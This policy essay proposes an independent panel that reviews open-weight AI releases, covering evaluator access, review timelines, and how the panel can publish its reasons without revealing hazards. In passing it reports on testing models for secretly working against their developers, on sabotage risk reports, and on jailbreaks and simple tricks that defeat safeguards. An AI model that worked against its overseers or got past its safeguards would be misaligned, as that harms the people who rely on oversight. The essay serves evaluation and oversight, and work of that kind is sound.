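In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic had made a similar commitment and delivered first. On 15 October, it announced that a METR team had "employee-like access" (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*) and can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR publishes its own conclusions, though Anthropic can redact confidential details.

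A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower access.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own analysis software, used on the models' internals |
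| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of the run's successive versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not employee-like. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he is glad of the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. He adds that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for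 OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce has published the fullest terms, for its pilot with OpenAI. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

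These agreements concern how models behave during training and inside the company, and none of them covers the decision to publish weights. The assessors also have little leverage, since OpenAI risks only some embarrassment if it turns down a request from Transluce. A developer would have a good reason to grant a release panel's requests, because refusing would prolong the standstill and delay the launch.

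Good access won't settle every question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

### What the developer should have to provide

The founding contract, or the law, should spell out the panel's rights, because a developer with a launch date will read every gap in its own favour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators then try to confirm or refute. For a release panel, the main claim might be that nobody could make the model useful for a given kind of attack for less than $5 million. To test it, the panel would need the following:

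- Thirty days with the final weights, and an early version about six weeks before that. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, which makes sense for a company's internal use of AI. For a release, the panel mostly needs an early start.
- Computing to match the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on it, which is what the sample budget allows for all the tests in one full review. Dangerous models may need more. The panel should pay for it from the levy.
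- Testers whom the developer cannot veto. It may object to a named person on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, and someone outside the company should decide. It should also lend the panel an engineer who knows the model, because the panel's staff could otherwise lose a week getting it to run properly.
- All the developer's own test results, including abandoned tests, along with its internal reviews and a description of the training data. Charnock and colleagues propose a good default: evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them.
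- Private interviews with staff the panel chooses, without a manager in the room. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A panel should be free to rely on such evidence in its ruling, after giving the developer a chance to answer.
- Secure machines whose logs the developer cannot read, or it will learn which tests to prepare for next time. The panel's altered copies may be more dangerous than the model it is reviewing, so it should keep them off the open internet and destroy those it no longer needs. Charnock and colleagues argue that work on the developer's premises is easier to secure, which is probably right for most reviews.
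- A signed statement from a senior executive that the file is complete and accurate, with penalties if it is not.

Cancelling an approval achieves nothing once the weights are out, so penalties after release have to apply to the developer's later models. If a developer hid an important result, the panel could require a full review and a 60-day wait for everything that developer publishes in the next two years. Before release, the panel can simply pause the review or assume that a missing test went badly. Lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, but a private panel would need to write its sanctions into the contract. Honest mistakes that the developer reports promptly should lead to nothing worse than a delay, or it will have a reason to hide them.

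Access also doesn't make up for weak testers or tests that nobody can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made this point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic, according to EconoTimes.

### From first notice to ruling

To give the evaluators a head start, the calendar below begins 60 days before the developer hands over the final weights, while the developer is still finishing the model and running its own safety tests. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its closed models since GPT-4, so there is precedent for this early access.

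| Day | Developer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | Gives notice of the model, the version it started from, the planned release date and any other reviewers it has approached | Draws the specialists, checks for conflicts and assigns evaluators |
| −45 | Supplies an early version and its test results so far | Screens the model and decides whether it needs a full review |
| −30 | Delivers documents and a staff list | Fixes the tests, danger lines and rival models for comparison; practises fine-tuning on the early version |
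| 0 | Hands over the final weights and the signed statement | Records the fingerprint and starts the clock |
| 1–5 | Answers questions within two working days | Repeats the developer's main tests on the final file |
| 4–18 | Makes staff available | Removes the safeguards, fine-tunes the model, tests the results and holds interviews |
| 14–20 | | Has a second team repeat a fifth of the tests |
| 21 | Receives the draft findings | |
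| 24 | Corrects factual errors and argues its case | Questions the developer, and hears from the government liaison |
| 25–29 | | Deliberates and writes its reasons |
| 30 | | Rules |

A model that passes the screen would skip most of this. The panel would spend about five days checking only that the final version is not much more capable than the early one. With 20 models a year, perhaps 16 would get this shorter review.

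A full review normally delays a release by 30 days, or less if the developer would have spent some of that time on documentation and hosting anyway.

The panel should choose the rival models for comparison by day −30 and keep them fixed, because new models can come out during a review. Two strong Chinese models came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and they made its release look less significant. If a developer could update the comparison whenever it liked, it would have a reason to delay until a rival released a more dangerous model. A developer whose model the panel refuses can ask for another review when a comparable model appears.

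The review clock should stop only while the panel is waiting for the developer. The panel could extend its own deadline once, by up to 15 days, if it publicly announces the extension and the reason for it. After that, it would have to rule on the evidence it has. Without this limit, a hesitant panel could block a model by never finishing its review.

The panel should also plan for overlapping reviews. If the four full reviews start at random times in the year and last 30 days each, the chance that at least two overlap is about 68%, and an overlap is almost certain once the 60 days of preparation are included. The 12 evaluators in the sample budget should therefore expect to work as two teams of six, and each can serve as the second team on the other's model. Launches tend to cluster before big conferences and after a rival's release, so three reviews at once are quite possible. The panel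 should have a contract with an outside testing group for those months, and check that group's ties to developers before it needs the help.

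## How can a panel give its reasons without publishing the hazard?

By day 30 of the review, the panel's files amount to instructions for making the model dangerous. They record which training data removed the safeguards, which laboratory steps the altered copy explained well, and how little the work cost. The panel still has to justify its ruling to people who must not read those files.

### Why a bare yes or no is not enough

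Published reasons serve as precedent. A developer planning next year's model can read why the panel refused this year's, and the panel has to explain itself if it treats two similar models differently. Publishing reasons also lets outsiders find mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers spotted an outdated virology test in the gpt-oss work because they had read the method, and they could not have spotted it from the conclusion alone.

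Giving reasons also offers some protection against capture. A panel that has come to favour a developer can easily approve a model without explanation, but it will struggle to write a detailed justification that withstands criticism from a hostile virologist. A captured panel might still manage it, so reasons don't prove that a panel is honest, but they give critics specific claims to challenge.

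### What a ruling can give away

Technical detail is the most obvious way for published reasons to leak the hazard. If the panel writes that a model became dangerous after 40 hours of fine-tuning on a certain kind of laboratory record, an attacker can try the same thing on an open model released last year.

Even an unexplained refusal reveals something, because people will infer that the panel found a dangerous ability, and thieves will then know whose weights to steal. How much outsiders learn depends on what else leads to refusals. Suppose the panel fully reviews 24 models and refuses six: two over biology, two over hacking, and two because the developer held back evidence. Before a ruling, a model has a 2 in 24 chance, or about 8%, of being refused over biology. After an unexplained refusal, the chance that biology was the reason is 2 in 6, or about 33%. If the panel names biology as the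 ground, the chance is 100%.

Even so, the panel should normally name the ground for its decision. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that they treat some of their closed models as possibly able to help novices make biological weapons, so attackers already know that such models may exist. Biosecurity officials need to know which danger to prepare for. The panel should warn the developer a few days before naming the ground, to give the developer time to tighten security around the weights.

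Omitting a section can also reveal the hazard. If rulings normally have a section on each field and one has no biology section, readers will guess why. All rulings, including approvals, should have the same headings and a closed annex, even when the annex holds only routine test logs.

### The bird flu papers

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to explain its reasons in public without revealing the hazard. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two manuscripts about H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely spreads between people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*.

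Both teams had made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Kawaoka's team combined one H5N1 gene with genes from an H1N1 virus, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Fouchier altered H5N1 itself, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread without contact.

The general finding was valuable because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but the specific mutations were hazardous information. In December 2011 the board therefore advised the journals to publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone rebuild the viruses.

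The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity explained its advice to withhold details of two H5N1 studies in a *Science* article on 31 January 2012 (reprinted in Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Appendix B*, 2013). Its members argued that the harm from misuse could be large enough to outweigh the benefits of full publication. The article did not describe how to make the virus, but any flu laboratory could learn from it that airborne H5N1 was achievable. The board later noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. Withholding the mutations would have slowed a competent imitator, but probably not stopped one.

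In February the World Health Organization called a meeting at which the authors presented unpublished data. Many people had concluded from press reports that Fouchier's virus was both airborne and deadly, but he explained that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Both authors then revised their manuscripts.

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, the board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

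The document is a good model for a release panel because it explains the disagreement without listing any mutations. The majority believed Fouchier's mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The minority believed the altered virus looked as harmful as its parent strain and that the paper could enable misuse soon. The majority expected the data to help officials recognise dangerous strains in animals. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. For later cases, the majority said papers should leave out information that would let someone build an H5N1 virus both highly lethal and airborne between mammals.

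In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributed the board's change of advice to a better understanding of the public health benefits. He said the researchers had been able to explain how few mutations the circulating viruses needed. That fact makes surveillance more urgent, but it also makes imitation easier.

Michael Osterholm, who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. The letter soon leaked, but outsiders could not judge the complaint because they had not attended the meeting. A release panel should publish a list of everyone who gave it evidence, even when it cannot publish the evidence.

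*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why approved readers never got the details

Under the 2011 advice, scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the missing details would need a way to get them privately, but nobody had built one. In March 2012 the board was still calling for such a system, and said that many of the difficulties were legal.

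American export rules exempt openly published research, but details sent privately to selected foreigners could lose that exemption and require licences. Freedom of information law was another obstacle, because anyone can request documents that a federal agency holds. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

Choosing who could read the details was also hard. H5N1 was circulating in poultry in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, whose laboratories had the most use for details of the mutations. Leaving them out would have defeated the purpose, but a list of everyone who needed the details could have run to hundreds of people, any of whom might pass them on. The board's majority also feared that the United States would seem to be withholding health information from countries whose cooperation it needed. The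 WHO meeting had already preferred publishing the papers in full after a delay.

A release panel that wants to restrict a model's weights to verified researchers would have similar trouble. It should have the contracts, identity checks and secure computers ready before its first case, because it could not set them up during a three-month refusal. A closed annex is easier to manage, since only the 21 members, a regulator and a few officials would need to read it.

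### Open and closed judgments

British courts have more experience of splitting a decision into public and secret parts. When a case, such as the deportation of a suspected terrorist, depends on intelligence whose disclosure would endanger national security, the judge can write an open judgment for everyone and a closed one containing the secret evidence. The person denied this evidence cannot read the closed judgment. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues on that person's behalf but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with them.

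In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates. Lawyers call a summary of this kind the gist. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), Lord Neuberger advised judges to identify every conclusion in the open judgment that relies on closed material, and to say as much about that material as they safely can. In the same case the Supreme Court held its first closed session to read a secret judgment and found nothing in it that affected the outcome, which suggests that officials can ask for more secrecy than they need.

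The developer knows its own model but would not see the panel's private test questions or a classified briefing from the government liaison, so it should get a gist of both. The panel should never refuse a release mainly on evidence that the developer had no chance to answer. British special advocates have long complained that they can't in practice call their own experts, so a cleared advocate for the developer should have a biologist or security specialist to consult.

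Closed judgments are of little use as precedents if later judges don't know they exist, and the English courts now keep a secure library of them. A release panel would need a similar library from the start, because its specialist members change from case to case.

### Publishing later

Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the company about 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles would similarly give labs time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This is sensible for a closed model, because one repair reaches every user.

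With open weights, publishing the details of an approval can be more dangerous than publishing those of a refusal. Few people have the weights of a refused model, but anyone can download those of an approved one and apply the panel's fine-tuning method to them, and later fixes won't reach the downloaded copies. The panel may have judged that the fine-tuned model stays below the danger threshold, but publishing the method would give attackers a starting point for exceeding it.

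A fixed expiry date would suit some withheld passages but not others. The panel could review each annex once a year and publish any passage that no longer helps attackers more than existing tools and papers do. It would have to give a fresh reason for withholding the rest.

### What AI companies let their assessors publish

Anthropic says it keeps some safety evidence private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training. A panel should treat these reasons separately, since a hazard can justify years of secrecy, but a trade secret about a model should matter much less once the developer has published the weights.

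AI companies gave outside assessors quite different terms in 2026. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

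METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own information, and could withdraw silently before clearing that information for publication. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected such choices, including how hard it contested redactions. A release panel could prevent silent withdrawal by keeping a public register of submissions, but it would be harder to remove an assessor's need for future access.

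Under the October agreement, Anthropic has no veto, and METR may disclose when the company has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. In its November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

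Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce must show OpenAI its report before publishing it and consider requests to redact non-public information. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about such models. The full findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The ban on publishing about internal models would not work for a release panel. Every model the panel refused might remain internal, so it could explain its approvals but not its refusals.

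| Assessor and company | Company's power over the text | What the assessor may disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the whole post | That approval was required |
| METR on four companies | Redaction and silent withdrawal, but no approval | Redactions it judges highly relevant |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Veto and redaction, neither used | That the powers existed |
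| METR on Anthropic, October terms | Redaction of non-public information | Redactions and their effect on findings |
| Apollo Research on OpenAI | Redaction requests, but not for bad news alone | Redactions, refused confirmations and their effect |
| Transluce on OpenAI | Redaction requests; no results on internal-only models | Restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### Checking what the panel leaves out

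An outside reader can compare the full text with the public version and report whether the cuts are fair. METR (2026) did something close to this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and discussed both the company's argument and the planned redactions. METR also reviewed a revised version and published both reviews with a list of the differences.

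METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents, evidence that a release panel will not have when it rules.

A reader with access to the private version should check the public summary as well as the redactions. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible,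 but it left readers more confident than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is too immature for anyone to develop safety standards from judgments whose evidence stays hidden. She is right that an attestation can't replace open debate about methods. But a release panel can publish its danger lines, its general methods and the reasoning behind its safety margins long before a case arrives, then keep the specific results and recipes secret.

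The panel could use two readers: a retired judge with security clearance, and a scientist in the relevant field who has no ties to AI developers. A national academy could appoint them, and their pay could come from the levy. METR's openness about its relationships shows why the readers should not also be evaluators who need developers' cooperation.

### A sample ruling

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, wants to publish the weights of its model Larkfield 4. The panel finds that the model would give too much help with biological weapons. It would publish the wording below in full, marking each conclusion that relies on the closed annex.

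| Part of the ruling | Published | Withheld | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | "By six votes to three, the panel refuses publication. The refusal lapses in three months unless the panel renews it with new reasons." | Nothing | |
| Evidence | "We tested the final weights, read Larkfield's own results and interviewed 11 employees. A second team repeated a fifth of the tests." | Employees' names; private test questions | Judge |
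| Biology | "With its safeguards removed, the model scored above our published danger line. We estimate that an attacker could do this for much less than $5 million." | Training data and method; exact cost; scores for each laboratory step | Scientist |
| Comparison | "No open model we tested scored above the line." | The rivals' names and scores | Scientist |
| Hacking | "The model scored below the line, even after we allowed for a year of better tools." | Software flaws it found, which the panel reports to the maintainers | A second scientist, from computer security |
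| Classified briefing | "We heard one. Our decision does not depend on it." | The briefing, though Larkfield gets a gist | Judge |
| Benefits | "Two hospitals could manage with an older model. One research group could not." | The hospitals' confidential plans | Judge |
| Dissent | "Three members would publish. They believe the model misses too many laboratory errors to help a novice." | The examples that both sides cite | Scientist |
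| Next steps | "We will reconsider if a comparable open model appears, or if Larkfield shows that an attack would cost more than $5 million." | Nothing | |
| Readers' statement | "We read the full ruling and found the summary fair. We asked the panel to restore two passages. It restored one." | The disputed passage | Both readers sign |

The panel withholds the rivals' names because its library of fine-tuned models is effectively a ranking of the best free tools for an attacker. It publishes the $5 million figure because Larkfield's main safety claim relied on it, and outsiders should know that the claim failed.

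The readers in this example disagreed with the panel about one passage. They should not be able to publish it themselves, because the panel can add a withheld passage later but cannot undo the publication of a hazard. They should be able to disclose the disagreement, as they do here, and send it to a second scientist, who would make a final decision within 14 days. If the second scientist sided with the readers, the panel would have to add the passage to the public ruling.

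## What can a panel do about developers who do not submit to it?

The sample ruling would require Larkfield to keep its model closed for three months. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models (also known as Zhipu AI), has made no commitment to the panel and could publish an equally dangerous model the next day. Anyone who wanted Larkfield's model, including criminals, could then download Z.ai's instead. If this happened often, the panel would hold back the developers careful enough to join it and send their users to developers who had not joined.

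### The models a panel would miss

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American panel might cover OpenAI's and Meta's open models, but it would cover these Chinese models only if their developers chose to join.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. According to its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested only hacking. It did little to get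 the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Users switch to open models when closed ones don't meet their needs. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, during the July break-in, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open models gain appeal as American companies and officials tighten access to their own. It gives the example of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a day after the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 to citizens. Z.ai can't have built the model in response, but customers who lost Fable 5 that week had a free alternative.

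A refusal achieves less if a non-member soon publishes an equal model. Suppose a dangerous release would do harm evenly over the two years before defenders caught up. If a non-member publishes an equal model four months after the panel refuses one, the refusal prevents a sixth of the harm. In the earlier example where only the four riskiest models waited, review paid for itself if a harmful release would do more than $40 million of damage. That figure would rise to $240 million with a four-month gap, or about $137 million with a seven-month gap. Both are well below the $1 billion that the House draft treats as catastrophic. The refusal would achieve more if defenders used the extra months, and very little if they started work only when the rival's model came out.

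The four-to-seven-month estimate applies to a developer publishing a model as good as the best closed ones. A developer whose model is no better than GLM-5.3 has no lead, so refusing the release would prevent almost nothing.

### The argument over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and had trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

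Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then tested the published model. On 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they reported that it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic had announced the same ability in its own Mythos Preview in April, and had given that model only to selected defenders. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders would benefit too.

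Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers come to see open ones as dangerous. But twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A release panel would care less about the bypass rate, because users could remove even much better safeguards, than about whether the model can carry out attacks that earlier open models could not.

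The most direct reply came from Nathan Lambert, who builds open models. In early October he wrote that if Mythos Preview's weights had come out by accident in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing risk rather than a sudden jump.

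A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, followed. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might undersell the turbulence ahead. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

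The large number of disclosures doesn't settle the argument. Each one means that someone found and reported a flaw, so the number would rise if defenders were using AI well. A panel would learn much more from attacks that investigators had traced to an open model.

Other writers had already argued for concentrating on defence. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers already have powerful tools and that defenders, who are more numerous and have more computing power, should get the best models. Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* and wants governments to improve computer security instead. They may well be right about hacking, since companies can patch software in days. The argument is much weaker for biology, because vaccines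 take far longer to develop and distribute.

### When "others will release it anyway" should count

Marginal risk is the right measure, but it depends on what other developers have done or will do, and the developer under review has a strong incentive to exaggerate what they have done or will do. The panel should give different weight to different claims about other developers.

| Developer's claim | Weight in the ruling |
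|---|---|
| People can already download an equal model | Full, once the panel has fine-tuned and tested both |
| A non-member has announced one | None yet; the panel reconsiders when the weights are out |
| A non-member will probably publish one within months | May shorten a refusal, but does not justify approval |
| Another member is about to publish one | None, because the panel will rule on that model too |
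| A closed model offers the same help | Some, depending on how much misuse its developer stops |

It is circular for a member to justify a release by claiming that other members are about to publish. If five members each tell the panel that the other four are about to publish, their forecasts help to justify the releases that would make those forecasts true.

Closed models also help criminals, which deserves some weight. Uren describes a poorly skilled hacker who used the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies by claiming to be doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Still, a closed-model developer that learns of such a case can close the account and tighten its filters.

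A developer could also help create the rival model it cites. Hedlin proposes that closed-model companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Such sales may be good for competition, but the panel should ask applicants about these contracts and ignore any rival model that the applicant helped to train.

The panel also needs to limit the total rise from many small approvals. If it let each model score up to three points above the best downloadable one, five approvals in a row could add 15 points. It should therefore also compare each model with a baseline it sets every January, and cap the total rise from members' releases during the year. Increases from non-members would not count towards the cap, since the panel could not have prevented them.

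Refusing a model that adds little risk also deprives the public of little, because users have the same substitute that attackers do. So if others will release a similar model anyway, the panel's ruling matters less, whether it approves or refuses. Developers usually use this argument to claim more than that.

### Would a panel entrench the closed-model companies?

If the panel refused the strongest open models, their developers would sell access to them instead, and the most capable AI would come only from a few companies, on terms they could change. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article). *when guardrails go wrong*, a DeepLearning.AI commentary, accuses closed-model companies of dramatically increasing their lobbying against open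 rivals.

The accusation is plausible, since free models threaten those companies' sales. But companies have lobbied on both sides, and MacCarthy credits Nvidia and its allies with keeping open models out of the American voluntary review.

Publishing weights also spreads power less widely than its supporters suggest, because a few companies still decide what to train and whether to publish the next version. Meta, for example, kept Muse Spark closed. However, people who already have a model's weights can keep using it whatever the company does later, and they would not have that security if a panel had refused the release.

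A panel could reduce the advantage to closed models by reviewing them too, testing whether their filters and account bans work. Some closed models would probably do poorly. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Reviewing closed models would cost more than the sample budget allows, though their developers would already be paying the levy.

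In each ruling, the panel could also count how many independent companies offer a comparable model, and treat a release as more valuable when only one or two do. That would give the members who work with open models a specific number to use in their arguments.

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, worry that new American rules could inadvertently ban open models. A fixed risk threshold could do this as ordinary models improved past it. The panel should keep the marginal-risk test, even though developers will abuse it, because comparing each model with what people can already download prevents such a ban.

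### When rivals agree on a panel

Having each developer join on condition that the others do is the obvious way to cover more developers, but it is also the riskiest under American antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow progress below what competition would produce, making their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A shared panel with a standstill could face the same complaint, and signatures on its founding contract would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than replies to an essay.

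Good intentions may not protect a panel from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 1988 the Court held that antitrust law also applied to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a fire-safety association's standards meeting with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit. Closed-model companies that used a panel to keep out open models would be doing something similar.

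The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Each developer should therefore sign its own contract with the panel, and that contract should not depend on anyone else's. People from outside the industry should set the thresholds, and the panel should not share one member's launch dates with another. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge such a plan, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring review would be safer, because developers obeying it would not need an agreement among themselves.

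### Reaching developers who stay out

A panel can test a non-member's model without the developer's cooperation if the weights are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way in July, within weeks of its release. It judged that the model was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai, the developer, had reported no cyber results. The panel would need such tests anyway for its library of fine-tuned rival models, so publishing a short verdict on each would take little extra work.

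That verdict comes too late to stop the release, but hosting sites and cloud companies could drop a model that failed the panel's tests without waiting for the kind of government order MacCarthy describes. Copies would stay on other sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope. Each company should decide alone, because several cloud companies sell closed models and a joint refusal could look like an illegal boycott.

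American sanctions on Z.ai illustrate the limits of restricting the developer. The company is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, yet its GLM-5.2 model led the open-weight rankings in June. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*, treats the listing as a risk for businesses that send data through Z.ai's own service, but notes that users who download the weights control where their data goes. SecureWorld's *Alert* likewise concludes that American export controls cannot currently restrict models like GLM-5.2.

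Licences work only if users obey them, which a bank might do but a criminal would not. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) lists a condition in GLM-5.3's licence that requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold, and adds that courts have not tested many of these custom terms.

Governments could use their spending to reward developers who submit to the panel. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to favour those models in its own purchasing. Approval by a release panel could be one of the standards. This would probably bring in American companies that would otherwise stay out, but Chinese developers would not be eligible. Insurers could put pressure on developers from any country by charging businesses more for cyber cover if they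 ran a model that had failed the panel's tests.

All these measures affect lawful businesses much more than attackers. Their main use is to give developers a commercial reason to submit their next model. When a dangerous model has already been released, the panel can do more good by warning defenders and by reporting the flaws the model finds to the software's maintainers.

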